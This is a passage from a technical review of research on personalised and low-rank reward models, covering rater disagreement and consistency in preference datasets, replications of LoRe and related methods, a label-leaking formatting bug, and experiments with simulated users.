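Leaving out the default also means that each score is based on very few choices. A participant saw about 14 prompts on the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions, or roughly seven on each. For the average American, dropping the default choices leaves about three per dimension. Someone who picked at random among the three non-default responses would have an expected score of 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.24 over three choices. Indifferent people would therefore also produce scores scattered around the middle, so some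 of the apparent variety must be noise.

Most preference datasets use temperature sampling, in which a model writes each response separately and picks its words partly at random. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues drew sets of four responses to a prompt this way, only 15% of the sets, on average across models, included a response expressing traditional values, and 30% included one expressing survival values. Raising the temperature, which makes the choice of words more random, did not reliably increase these percentages.

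To get more varied responses, Community Alignment uses negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. In practice, a model is prompted to write all four responses at once and to make them "represent diverse values". This method raised coverage of traditional values from 15% to 60% and coverage of survival values from 30% to 53%, although the instruction named neither.

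Jiang and colleagues found similar homogeneity without choosing value dimensions beforehand. They gave 100 open-ended prompts to 25 models, collected 50 responses per prompt from each model, and measured similarity with text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. The average similarity among one model's responses to a prompt exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

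*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputes these findings because Jiang and colleagues compared responses to the same prompt with responses to unrelated prompts, which naturally differ more, and included no human baseline. These objections weaken the claim that models are unusually repetitive, but they matter less for measuring rank, which depends on how much the responses in a dataset differ, whether or not people would have written more varied ones. The critique also finds that prompting reliably makes responses more diverse, which is consistent with the results of negatively correlated sampling.

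### How similar responses lower the apparent rank

The coverage figures suggest how large the effect on rank could be. Suppose liking or disliking traditional answers typically shifts people's choices by 20 percentage points when a traditional answer is available, and has no effect otherwise. With 15% coverage, the typical (root-mean-square) shift over all prompts is 20 × √0.15, or 7.7 points. With 60% coverage, it is 15.5 points.

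In the previous section's example of 500 raters and 500 pairs with a tenth of the cells filled, a dimension needed a shift of 7.1 points to be detectable and 12.2 points to improve predictions. With ordinary sampling, this dimension would barely be detectable, and a model would predict better without it. Negatively correlated sampling doubles the signal, which helps as much as collecting four times as many comparisons, so the dimension would clearly be worth including. The same people can therefore appear to have fewer dimensions of taste because the models' responses differed less.

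Negatively correlated sampling may also distort a spectrum computed from Community Alignment. Llama 3.3 generated every response in the dataset, so the responses probably share much of its style. They may also differ mainly along the few contrasts that the model associates with diverse values. The spectrum could then show a handful of strong value dimensions and miss tastes in style or humour.

The survey also does not show that two dimensions are enough to describe people's preferences. The researchers chose the dimensions in advance. For each prompt, they varied the responses along only one dimension and scored choices only on that dimension. If length or tone also influenced people's choices, the scores would not show it.

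An earlier exploratory study gives some support for the choice. About 200 people in each country judged curated responses and described or wrote the responses they would have preferred. When the researchers sorted these answers by the values they reflected, the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions stood out. However, the researchers had already picked four candidate dimensions, and participants saw only 14 prompts. Inglehart and Welzel found the dimensions by factor analysis, but the answers they analyzed were about matters such as God, abortion and national pride, which are far from most requests to a chatbot.

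### What people disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues looked for pairs where some raters preferred one response and some the other, leaving out those where every rater declared a tie or had only a slight preference. These disagreements made up 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read 100 of them from each dataset and listed ten sources of disagreement. A pair could have several sources, so the percentages for the sources add up to more than 100.

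| Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
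| Errors | 14% | 24% |

They conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than rater mistakes, since over 75% of cases involved factors such as length, complexity or an unclear request. Three of them independently classified 50 further pairs from each dataset and reached moderate agreement, with a kappa of just under 0.6 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

The classification gives plausible reasons for disagreement, but it can't show that individual raters have stable tastes, because each rater answered only once per pair. It also covers only disputed pairs, so it doesn't show whether length differs more in those pairs than in the ones people agree on. The ten sources of disagreement don't necessarily correspond to ten dimensions of preference.

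### How much disagreement is stable

Researchers can measure stable disagreement by comparing how often two people disagree to how often one person answers the same question differently when asked again. Saravanan and colleagues add that some people may have no preference but have to choose anyway, which complicates the comparison. Repeated questions alone can't identify these people, but a "no preference" option can show how common they are.

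The most relevant repeat data come from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like chatbot answers that use personal information about them. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same response 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, so the overall figure has a margin of error of at least 11 points either way.

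If people gave the same answer twice 68% of the time, and their two answers were independent, even a perfect model of each person would be right only 68% to 80% of the time. The figure would be 80% if people picked their favoured response equally reliably on every pair, and 68% if they were certain on some pairs and guessed on the rest. These bounds are approximate because participants could also answer "about the same", which the researchers counted as a change if it was the second answer. The researchers had screened the pairs for substantial differences, so choices between more similar responses may be even less stable.

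Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found 683 cases in PRISM where one participant happened to rate two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of them (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

These changes may overstate how unstable comparisons are, because someone who rates everything 20 points lower the second time still prefers the same response. The researchers also examined 44 exact repeats and judged that in 25 of them the participant probably had no real preference, as with the greeting. But they had selected these repeats for their inconsistency, so the numbers don't show how common such answers are.

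Ghafouri and colleagues found a different pattern in PluriHarms, a dataset where people rate how harmful prompts are. When two prompts meant the same thing but used different words, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. The less consistent half of raters also gave harm scores that were 13 points lower on average, which the researchers take as evidence that inconsistency is not just random noise. The scale could explain part of this gap, since someone who rates most prompts near 100 has little room to vary. Either way, a difference in consistency could look like a difference in values in an analysis of rank.

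In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one person rated images again after six months, with a weighted kappa of 0.54 between the two rounds. Zhang, Wang and colleagues report lower values for agreement between different people, 0.27 in MultiPref and 0.39 in HelpSteer2. We would expect people to agree more with themselves than with each other if their tastes are stable, but one person's image ratings are weak evidence about text.

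In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were and later repeated some ratings with the responses in reverse order. No rating changed by more than one point on a five-point scale. People may therefore be more consistent in judging how similar responses are than in deciding which they prefer.

No published study appears to have measured both kinds of disagreement with the same people and the same language-model responses, so the stable share remains unknown. That share could be large even if people often change their minds. Suppose one person asked twice gives different answers 32% of the time, as in the memory study, and two people disagree 40% of the time. By Saravanan and colleagues' formula, this 8-point gap means lasting differences between people typically shift the chance of choosing a response by 20 points. If ten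 equally strong dimensions produced that shift, each would contribute about 6 points, which is less than the roughly 10 points needed to detect a dimension in one language of Community Alignment.

### The missing spectrum

Nobody appears to have published a spectrum or factor analysis of how raters differ in Community Alignment or any other dataset in the first table. The closest recent work is *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), which analyses 30 measures that people used to evaluate language models. Four factors had eigenvalues above 1, a common cut-off for keeping a factor. Fitting three or five factors gave impossible values, such as factors that together explained more than 100% of a measure's variance. When the researchers tested five factors they had expected from theory, they couldn't distinguish task effectiveness from reasoning.

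This analysis shows which measures rise and fall together. If good models score well on every measure, the measures will be strongly correlated even when all raters have the same taste. Finding four factors among the measures is therefore compatible with people disagreeing along any number of dimensions. Mukherjee and colleagues did analyze differences between raters, but only within panels of three.

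DICES-350 would be the easiest dataset to analyse, because its table of ratings has no gaps. An analyst could subtract each conversation's average rating, compute the spectrum and compare it with the spectra of shuffled tables. This would give the rank of raters' disagreement about safety, including differences in their general strictness. The shared prompts in Community Alignment are better for studying ordinary preferences, but the analyst would have to treat each language separately, allow for four-way choices and handle a table in which most raters have at least 90% of their entries missing. Even a clear result would apply only to the differences that Llama 3.3 produced between the responses.

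## Low-rank reward models fitted to real annotators

No spectrum has been published, so researchers have to judge the low-rank assumption by fitting a low-rank reward model to some of people's comparisons and testing how well it predicts the rest. LoRe (2025) reported the most striking result, a gain of 8.5 percentage points over a single-reward model on PRISM. Later attempts to repeat it have found much smaller gains or none.

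### How LoRe works

LoRe, by Bose and colleagues, builds on an existing reward model trained on pooled comparisons. The model's network turns each prompt and response into 4,096 features. LoRe leaves this network unchanged and adds a *B* × 4,096 matrix that converts the features into *B* scores, which are the reward basis. Each person has *B* nonnegative weights that add up to one, and the person's reward for a response is the weighted average of its scores.

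For example, suppose *B* is two, and the first response in a pair scores 2 points higher than the second on one function and 1 point lower on the other. Someone who gives these functions weights of 0.75 and 0.25, respectively, has a reward gap of 0.75×2 − 0.25×1 = 1.25, and therefore a 78% chance of choosing the first response. Someone with the weights reversed has a gap of −0.25 and a 44% chance.

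LoRe fits the matrix and everyone's weights together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It averages the loss over each person's comparisons first, so people who supplied many comparisons don't count for more. For an unseen user, it keeps the matrix fixed and fits only the *B* weights to that person's comparisons.

Because the weights add up to one, *B* functions allow at most *B* − 1 dimensions of disagreement. With *B* = 1, LoRe reduces to a single reward model shared by everyone.

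### What LoRe reported

From the TL;DR dataset of Reddit summaries, Bose and colleagues kept the 40 workers with at least 50 comparisons. They learned the reward basis from 20 of them and treated the other 20 as unseen users, fitting each one's weights to 50 comparisons. With 150 training comparisons from each of the first 20 workers, LoRe predicted 66.5% of held-out choices, compared with 63.7% for a single-reward model. With 100 comparisons each, the figures were 65.6% and 60.0%. These are averages over both groups of workers and 20 random splits.

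LoRe's lead over the single-reward model halved, from 5.6 points to 2.8, when each worker supplied 50 more comparisons. The single-reward model improved by 3.7 points and LoRe by only 0.9. If personal tastes explained the lead, we would expect it to hold or grow, since extra data should make those tastes easier to estimate. A shortage of data was probably holding the single-reward model back, because it had to learn 4,096 coefficients from 2,000 comparisons. The shortage was artificial, since the average worker had made well over a thousand comparisons.

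The PRISM experiment split 1,286 people into two equal groups. People supplied an average of fewer than four training comparisons each. LoRe scored 71.0%, compared with 62.5% for the single-reward model. It did equally well on seen and unseen users, and its gain over the single-reward model was 10 points for unseen users.

Neither result reveals the rank. Bose and colleagues chose *B* by cross-validation from values between 2 and 50, but don't report which value they selected. On TL;DR, any value of 20 or more would let each of the 20 training workers have their own reward function. LoRe could therefore have achieved its gain on that dataset without imposing any low-rank structure on those workers.

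### How much accuracy personal tastes could add

Accuracy measures how often a model predicts the response a person chose, so knowing that person's taste helps only on pairs where it reverses the prediction. If the average person chooses the first response 67% of the time, the model should still predict the first response for someone whose chance of choosing it is 57% or 77%.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the population's average chance of choosing the first response varies from pair to pair around 50%, with a standard deviation of 17.5 points. If that variation follows a bell curve, a single-reward model that knew the averages exactly would be right 64% of the time. Now add lasting personal tastes that shift each person's chances independently:

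| Typical personal shift | Accuracy if the model knew every person's taste exactly | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 71% | 7 points |
| 10 points | 66% | 2 points |
| 6 points | 65% | Under 1 point |

The 20-point shift comes from the earlier example based on repeated comparisons, and 6 points is the share of each of its ten dimensions. Even with perfect estimates, adding any one of these dimensions to a single-reward model would therefore raise accuracy by less than a point. Results in this field typically vary by half a point to a point between random splits, so accuracy is a poor way to count dimensions one at a time.

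The same calculation makes LoRe's PRISM result look too good. Raising accuracy on unseen users from 61% to 71% would require a perfect estimate of each user's tastes, and those tastes would have to shift choices by about 22 points. LoRe had fewer than four yes-or-no answers per user from which to estimate those tastes.

### A formatting error and a rerun

Eldagla and colleagues found an error in the code that Bose and colleagues released. The code stored each chosen response as a string but each rejected response as a Python list, so rejected responses reached the model wrapped in brackets and quotation marks. A model could tell which response was preferred from the punctuation, and accuracy was about 98%. Accuracy fell to about 59% once the formatting was fixed, no better than the pretrained reward model that LoRe builds on.

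According to Eldagla and colleagues, private correspondence with LoRe's creators indicated that the error had affected the published accuracies. But the error doesn't fully explain them, because the faulty code gives 98% rather than the published 71%, and a single-reward model trained on the same features should have benefited from the same clue. The published gain on PRISM is unreliable and remains unexplained.

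*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* reports an independent rerun on similar splits of the same datasets. Its own method, variational reward factorisation (VRF), represents each user and each basis function as a probability distribution, and gives a user more weight on the functions whose distributions are closest to theirs. For all the trained models, the researchers fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, instead of using frozen features. The table compares the rerun's accuracies with the original ones. VPL uses a neural network to summarise a person's past comparisons as a list of numbers, and PAL is described below.

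| Model | TL;DR, 100 comparisons: original | Rerun | TL;DR, 150 comparisons: original | Rerun | PRISM: original | Rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-reward | 60.0% | 59.5% | 63.7% | 60.9% | 62.5% | 60.1% |
| VPL | 62.9% | 58.1% | 63.1% | 57.7% | 61.4% | 59.2% |
| PAL | 64.5% | 59.8% | 64.1% | 61.2% | 64.9% | 60.8% |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 61.3% | 66.5% | 61.7% | 71.0% | 60.0% |

LoRe's advantage disappeared on PRISM, even though each person supplied about nine training comparisons instead of four. On TL;DR, LoRe still led by 1.8 points with 100 comparisons per worker and by 0.8 with 150, so its lead narrowed as it had in the original experiment. VRF scored 61.8% on PRISM, 1.7 points above the single-reward model, and 62.9% on TL;DR with 150 comparisons per worker, 2.0 points above it.

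The TL;DR results are modest evidence that the workers differed in stable ways that a model could learn. TL;DR had far more comparisons per person than PRISM, so we would expect a personalised model to do best on it.

### A single-reward model that beat its personalised rivals

Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) obtained a more negative result on PRISM in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*. They mainly tested whether a more accurate reward model is better at steering a language model's output, and found only a weak relationship. They trained several personalised reward models and a single-reward baseline on the same data, using Qwen2.5-0.5B. The training data came from 1,232 people in PRISM, with an average of 22 comparisons each. Another 139 people, unseen in training, had an average of 14.5 comparisons each. Some of each person's comparisons were used to fit that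 person's weights and the rest for testing.

| Model | Accuracy on all test comparisons | Accuracy on one comparison per person |
|---|---|---|
| Single-reward | 64.5% | 77.9% |
| PReF | 62.7% | 74.3% |
| PAL | 62.5% | 70.7% |
| LoRe, trained by alternating between basis and weights | 60.3% | 67.2% |
| VPL | 60.3% | 68.4% |
| LoRe | 56.5% | 66.0% |
| Separate network for each person | 49.7% | 52.8% |

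Rezk and colleagues put the right-hand column in their main text because their other measurements were too expensive to run on the full test set. That column covers only 139 comparisons, so each figure has a margin of error of roughly 7 points or more. The left-hand column is more reliable because it covers the full test set. The single-reward model leads in both columns, but on the full test set it beats PReF and PAL by only about 2 points.

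The separate networks did no better than chance, so sharing information between people helps when each supplies about 20 comparisons. But the model that did best used a single reward function for everyone, so these results don't show that a few shared functions describe people's tastes.

Rezk and colleagues attribute the conflict with earlier work to released code that doesn't reproduce published results, missing single-reward baselines, and datasets that differ from paper to paper. They also modified PReF to score one response at a time and changed its initialisation, so their PReF result isn't a strict replication.

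### PAL and shared adapters

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has two versions. In the first, each person has an ideal response, represented by a point, and prefers responses that lie closer to it. Everyone's ideal point is a weighted average of the same *K* prototype points, so the model needs only *K* weights to describe a new person. In the second, the prototypes are functions of the prompt, and a person's reward is a weighted average of *K* scores. Bose and colleagues point out that this second version is a special case of LoRe's model.

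The number of prototypes doesn't always equal the rank of the rewards. PAL's first version passes both the responses and the ideal points through a neural network before measuring distance. If the network were linear, *K* prototypes would give rewards of rank at most *K*. But a nonlinear network can bend the straight line between two prototypes into a curve that extends in many directions, so the rewards of people who differ in only one number could have a much higher rank.

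Chen and colleagues tested PAL on a version of TL;DR in which the majority of users always favour the longer summary and the minority always favour the shorter one. With two prototypes, PAL predicted 92.8% of choices by seen users and, after ten comparisons each, 91.6% by unseen ones, compared with 58.9% and 55.4% for a non-personalised method. The experiment shows that PAL can recover two opposed types of user from a few comparisons, but it does not measure the workers' own preferences.

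Rezk and colleagues may have used similar labels, since they describe TL;DR as containing "binary stylistic preferences". Their accuracies of 87.0% for PAL and 82.6% for LoRe are also far above the 60–67% in studies that used the workers' own choices. The single-reward model scored 73.7%.

PAL's evidence from real choices comes from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset in which people choose between two generated images. On 7,804 test comparisons, PAL was about 2% more accurate than PickScore, a much larger single-reward model, when both were trained on the first version of the dataset. The models also differed in architecture, so personalisation may not account for the whole gain.

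*A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses "low rank" in a different sense. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a network by adding the product of two thin matrices to its existing weights. In the paper's method, P-ShareLoRA, everyone shares one of the thin matrices and each person has their own version of the other. On TL;DR, P-ShareLoRA scored 74.65% with Llama-3 8B and 66.93% with GPT-J 6B, compared with 73.25% and 66.13% for the best earlier methods.

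Even if P-ShareLoRA fitted people perfectly, their rewards could have a very high rank, because its low rank restricts how the network's weights can change but puts almost no limit on how many ways people can differ. With a shared matrix of rank 8 and a layer 4,096 units wide, each person's own matrix contains 32,768 numbers, whereas a model with eight shared reward functions would describe each person with only eight.

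### What the personal weights contribute

A personalised model can beat its baseline by learning a better average reward, even if its personal weights are useless. To separate the effect of the personal weights from that of a better average, Eldagla and colleagues wrote each person's weights as a population average plus a personal deviation. Their model, reward basis decomposition, also allows negative weights and penalises large coefficients. After fitting it, they set all the deviations to zero and measured the loss in accuracy.

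They tested the model on 200 English-speaking raters from Community Alignment, with a median of 225 pairs each. It predicted about 67% of held-out choices, 3 percentage points more than the pretrained reward model. Removing the deviations changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points, so almost all of the gain came from the shared reward. The result was the same when they removed the penalty on deviations and when they included only the 37 raters with at least 250 pairs.

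Adapting to new people didn't help either. The researchers learned the reward basis from 140 raters and then fitted deviations for the other 60:

| Pairs used to fit the person's deviation | Accuracy with the shared reward alone | Accuracy after adapting |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

On PRISM, where each person supplied far less data, the personal deviations again gave no reliable improvement. On both datasets, a reward function fitted to one person predicted that person's choices no better than a function fitted to someone else.

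To check that the method could find personal tastes, Eldagla and colleagues planted some in the PRISM features. They divided people into two groups with opposite preferences along one direction and gave each person 15 pairs. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. But the weakest signal they planted was half the size of a typical difference between two responses, so the test doesn't show whether the method would find weaker tastes. Because they planted the signal directly in the features, the test also couldn't show whether the pretrained reward model had discarded the information that people disagree about.

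There is also less data per person than it appears, because each four-way choice in Community Alignment gives three pairs. The 225 pairs per person probably represent about 75 choices, and the model trained on 60% of them, or about 45. With 45 choices per person, a null result rules out strong, simple disagreements along the directions in the features, but it doesn't rule out a large number of weak ones.

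*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) reports a related swap test, in which LoRe, PAL, VPL and PReF chose among 64 generated texts on XRec, a benchmark whose users appear repeatedly. Giving each user someone else's fitted parameters changed the ROUGE-L score, which measures overlap with a reference text on a scale from zero to one, by at most 0.0008. Overlap is a crude substitute for a person's judgement, but the parameters had almost no effect on which texts the methods selected.

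### Personal differences that accuracy misses

People in PRISM differ consistently in how they use the rating scale. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) trained a single-reward model on the dataset, then fitted a slope and an offset for each of 1,394 people to convert the model's rewards into that person's ratings. It pulled both numbers towards the population average for people with few ratings. This reduced the typical error in predicting held-out ratings by 8.6%, from 25.5 to 23.3 points on the 100-point scale.

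Accuracy on pairs stayed at 68.3% because these corrections don't change the order of anyone's rewards. Part of the improvement in ratings came from the offsets, which don't affect comparisons. The slopes represent differences in decisiveness, which leave the reward matrix at rank one.

Log loss, which measures the accuracy of predicted probabilities, can capture these differences because it penalises confident mistakes more than hesitant ones. Raj's corrections reduced log loss by 5.7% on average, but the median change was close to zero, so a minority of people with unusual ratings accounted for most of the improvement.

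Log loss also shows that single-reward models can be badly overconfident. In the VRF paper, the single-reward model picked the right response on PRISM 60% of the time, but its log loss was 0.686, barely better than the 0.693 it would have scored by predicting 50% for every pair. VRF reduced the loss to 0.635, but partly by making all uncertain predictions less extreme, so a lower log loss doesn't prove that a model has learned people's tastes.

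### Accuracy with different numbers of shared functions

The VRF paper is one of two studies that varied the number of shared functions on human data. It tested 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 functions. Accuracy peaked at 8 on TL;DR and 12 on PRISM, then declined slightly as more were added. The paper concludes that a few functions are enough to capture the diversity of a population's preferences. But with only 20 training workers on TL;DR and about nine comparisons per person on PRISM, extra functions would be hard to estimate even if people's preferences had a much higher rank.

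It is also unclear how much of VRF's gain comes from having several functions. Its training procedure includes a term that pushes the functions apart and another that reduces the influence of pairs on which they disagree. Removing either term lowered accuracy on PRISM to 58.2%, below the single-reward model's 60.1%. VRF's lead over PAL, its closest rival, was largest when an unseen user had supplied only one comparison. One comparison reveals little about a person, so much of that lead probably came from a better estimate of what people have in common.

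Eldagla and colleagues tried 1, 5, 8, 10 and 20 functions on Community Alignment. Reward basis decomposition performed about equally well with all of them. LoRe did best with one function, which makes it a single-reward model, and scored about 3 points lower with five or more. It correctly predicted 99.5% of its training comparisons but only 61% of the held-out ones, compared with 72.5% and 67% for reward basis decomposition. LoRe had therefore overfitted its training data, and it did worse with more functions because it doesn't penalise large coefficients.

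Another of their checks shows why a spectrum of fitted coefficient vectors would be misleading. They divided 941 raters into two random halves and fitted a shared reward to each. The two coefficient vectors pointed in quite different directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.37 (1 would mean the same direction). Yet the two rewards' scores on held-out pairs had a correlation of 0.92, and each half's reward predicted the other half's choices almost as well as its own. The difference between the vectors would look like disagreement in a spectrum of coefficients, so an analyst should instead compare the rewards that people's fitted functions give to actual responses.

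### Why the studies disagree

The table below gives the gains in percentage points. For LoRe on Community Alignment, the single-reward model is LoRe with one function.

| Model and source | Dataset | Raters | Comparisons per rater for fitting | Shared functions | Gain over a single-reward model | Gain over more functions or a model per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe, Bose and colleagues | TL;DR | 40 | 100 or 150 (50 if unseen) | Chosen from 2–50 | 5.6 or 2.8 | — |
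| LoRe, Bose and colleagues | PRISM | 1,286 | Under 4 | Chosen from 2–50 | 8.5 (unreliable) | — |
| LoRe, VRF paper | TL;DR | 40 | 100 or 150 (50 if unseen) | — | 1.8 or 0.8 | — |
| LoRe, VRF paper | PRISM | 1,246 | 9–10 | — | −0.1 | — |
| VRF, VRF paper | TL;DR | 40 | 150 (50 if unseen) | 8 | 2.0 | Slight, over 20 functions |
| VRF, VRF paper | PRISM | 1,246 | 9–10 | 12 | 1.7 | Slight, over 20 functions |
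| LoRe, Rezk and colleagues | PRISM | 1,371 | 22 (under 15 if unseen) | — | −8.0 | 6.9, over a network per person |
| LoRe, Eldagla and colleagues | Community Alignment | 200 | About 135 pairs | 5–20 | −2.8 | — |
| Reward basis decomposition, Eldagla and colleagues | Community Alignment | 200 | About 135 pairs | 1–20 | −0.1 (from personal deviations) | None, over 20 functions |

The columns for raters, comparisons and shared functions show the limits of each study, not the rank of people's preferences. A gain over a single-reward model shows at most that people differ, and doing worse than one doesn't mean that they agree. The last column comes closest to testing low rank. A model with a few functions would support the assumption if it matched or beat more flexible models even when each person supplied plenty of data. With 20 comparisons per person, the flexible models would do worse whatever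 the true rank.

Several choices unrelated to people's tastes change accuracy more than personalisation does. Rezk and colleagues trained a single-reward model that averaged its rewards over all the words of a response, and it scored 59.2% on PRISM, compared with 64.5% for the model that used only the last word's reward. Alternating between updating the basis and updating the weights raised LoRe from 56.5% to 60.3%. On another benchmark, which treats researchers' own paper titles as the preferred responses, the same change raised LoRe from 65.6% to 85.0%, level with the single-reward model. Eldagla and colleagues found that the random starting point alone changed validation accuracy by about 3 points.

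The size of the language model also affects accuracy. Raj's single-reward model, based on a network with 7 billion parameters, scored 64.0% on PRISM users who were not in its training data, about 3 points more than a version with 0.5 billion. The 64.0% is also higher than any of the personalised results in the VRF rerun. However, the two studies divided the data differently. The VRF study compared only the highest- and lowest-rated responses in each turn, which should have made the choices easier to predict, so the larger network may help more than the scores suggest.

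Some benchmarks for personalised reward models can't help resolve these conflicts. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) has only one query per user, so there are no earlier comparisons from which to estimate that user's weights. Raj reports that the best general-purpose reward models reach 75.9% on it, but this figure is not evidence of how many dimensions people's tastes have.

LoRe's large gain on PRISM was most plausibly an artefact, while the smaller gains on TL;DR probably reflect real but modest differences between workers. The null results on Community Alignment are harder to interpret because they all use features from one pretrained reward model. Its developers trained it to predict a single overall preference, so its features may lack information about what people disagree on. Repeating the experiment with features from a general language model would show whether the raters have similar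 tastes or the features fail to capture their differences.

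## Experiments with simulated users

Few real datasets have many people judging the same pair of responses. Shenfeld and colleagues describe learning shared reward functions without such overlap as ill-posed, so they ran most of their experiments on language models playing people. Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024) simulated users in *PersonalLLM* because, although they call human feedback the gold standard, they consider it impractical to collect throughout a method's development. *Same Verdict, Different Readers* (2026) uses simulated readers to train a system that rewrites fact-checking explanations, also to avoid collecting human preferences on a large scale.

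In many experiments with simulated users, the researchers chose the rank of the population's preferences when they defined the users. These experiments can show how well a method works when the low-rank assumption is true, but they can't test the assumption. When a language model simulates each user, nobody sets the rank in advance, so a low rank would be a finding, but only about how the model portrays differences between people.

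### Users mixed from ten reward models

The PersonalLLM benchmark has 10,402 open-ended prompts, each with eight responses from different language models. Ten existing reward models scored every response. Each simulated user is a list of ten non-negative weights that add up to one, and the user's reward for a response is the weighted sum of its ten scores. The reward matrix therefore has rank at most ten, however many users there are. Because the weights add up to one, users can disagree along at most nine dimensions.

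The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α controls how evenly each user's weight spreads over the reward models. Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on 1,000 seen users with 45 comparisons each and 1,000 unseen users with nine each. Each comparison paired the responses that the user scored highest and lowest, and the user always chose the higher-scoring one.

The second column of the table shows the expected sum of a user's squared weights. This sum is 1 for a user who copies a single reward model and 0.1 for one who weights all ten equally.

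| Setting | Sum of squared weights | Single-reward model | LoRe | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Very diverse" (α = 0.001) | 0.99 | 86.4% | 93.8% | 7.4 points |
| "Moderately diverse" (α = 0.01) | 0.92 | 87.5% | 94.1% | 6.6 points |
| "Near uniform" (α = 0.1) | 0.55 | 93.2% | 96.0% | 2.8 points |

In the most diverse setting, nearly every user is a copy of one of ten reward models, with about 100 seen users for each. LoRe only has to identify which one an unseen user matches, and nine noise-free answers are plenty for that. Even the "near uniform" users mostly favour one or two reward models.

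LoRe's gain fell from 7.4 points to 2.8 as α rose, even though the rank limit stayed at ten. The gain therefore depends on how much users differ, and it would be a poor guide to how many dimensions they differ along. The single-reward model's 86.4% also shows that the ten reward models mostly rate the same responses best and worst.

Two other personalised models, VPL (86.5%) and PAL (85.7%), did no better than the single-reward model in the most diverse setting. PAL failed to improve on it even though PAL represents people as mixtures of prototypes and these simulated users were almost exactly such mixtures. Since a low-rank method can fail on a low-rank population, the poor results of some of these methods on real annotators are only weak evidence against the low-rank assumption.

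Zollo and colleagues say that their simulated users do not faithfully represent human behaviour, and they offer the benchmark as a difficult environment for developing methods. *PAFO* (2026), a paper on fairness in personalised reward models, still uses it, drawing 100 users with α = 0.001 and giving each 20 comparisons. For a second dataset, the paper simulates 500 users and assigns each to one of five types, which limits the rank to five.

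### Users with 13 likes and dislikes

Barreto and colleagues defined their users by 13 features that a program can calculate from a text. Some are simple, such as length or the number of adverbs. Others depend on meaning, such as how many words in the response are synonyms of words in the prompt. Each user gives every feature a weight of +1 (like) or −1 (dislike) and always chooses the response with the higher weighted total. There are 2¹³, or 8,192, possible users, but the rank is at most 13.

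The chance *p* that a user likes any given feature controls how much the population agrees. At *p* = 0.5 there is no shared taste. At the default of 0.7, the average weight on each feature is 0.4, so the shared reward accounts for 0.4², or 16%, of the squared weights. The other 84% is disagreement, spread evenly over all 13 features. The researchers trained the model on 192,000 judgements from 60 raters and tested it on 500 other raters. That is about 3,200 training judgements per rater, compared with about 22 per person in the largest PRISM experiment described earlier.

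The reward-feature model had to learn its own features from the choices instead of receiving the 13 real ones, and the researchers varied how many it could learn. With 32 or more, accuracy barely fell as the raters' tastes became more diverse. With 32 or 128, accuracy also kept rising slightly as new users supplied more answers. So the model worked well with more than twice as many functions as the true rank. Learned features only approximate the real ones, and extra features can make up for some of the error. This suggests that a fitted model may do best with more functions than the rank when data are plentiful, whereas the earlier examples showed that it can do best with far fewer when data are scarce.

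The table shows how the accuracy of the 32-feature model on unseen users depended on the number of answers each one gave.

| Answers from the new user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

A single-reward model scored about 63%, so the personalised model was worse than no personalisation when it had five answers or fewer. The simulated users never chose at random, so we expect real users to need more answers to reach the same accuracy.

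Barreto and colleagues also tested whether an ordinary reward model's features could be adapted to individual users. They trained a reward model without rater identities, froze its 1,024 features and fitted a separate set of weights to ten answers from each new user. Adapting the model raised its accuracy from 62.6% to 62.9%, compared with 70.5% for the reward-feature model. They conclude that features learned without rater identities don't capture what users disagree about. The comparison isn't quite fair, because ten answers had to determine 1,024 weights in the ordinary model and only 32 in the reward-feature model.

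The result still strengthens one explanation for the null results on Community Alignment, which is that the frozen features Eldagla and colleagues used had already lost the information that people disagree about. The reward-feature model instead adjusted its whole network while it learned to tell raters apart.

In another experiment, the researchers treated existing reward models as users, eight on UltraFeedback (a large collection of prompts and responses) and ten on PersonalLLM. They left out one reward model, learned features from the rest, and adapted to the one left out with 50 comparisons. They kept only pairs on which at least three reward models disagreed with the majority, so on UltraFeedback, always predicting the majority's choice could be right for at most five of the eight models. The reward-feature model matched or clearly beat both the single-reward model and the version with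 frozen features in most cases.

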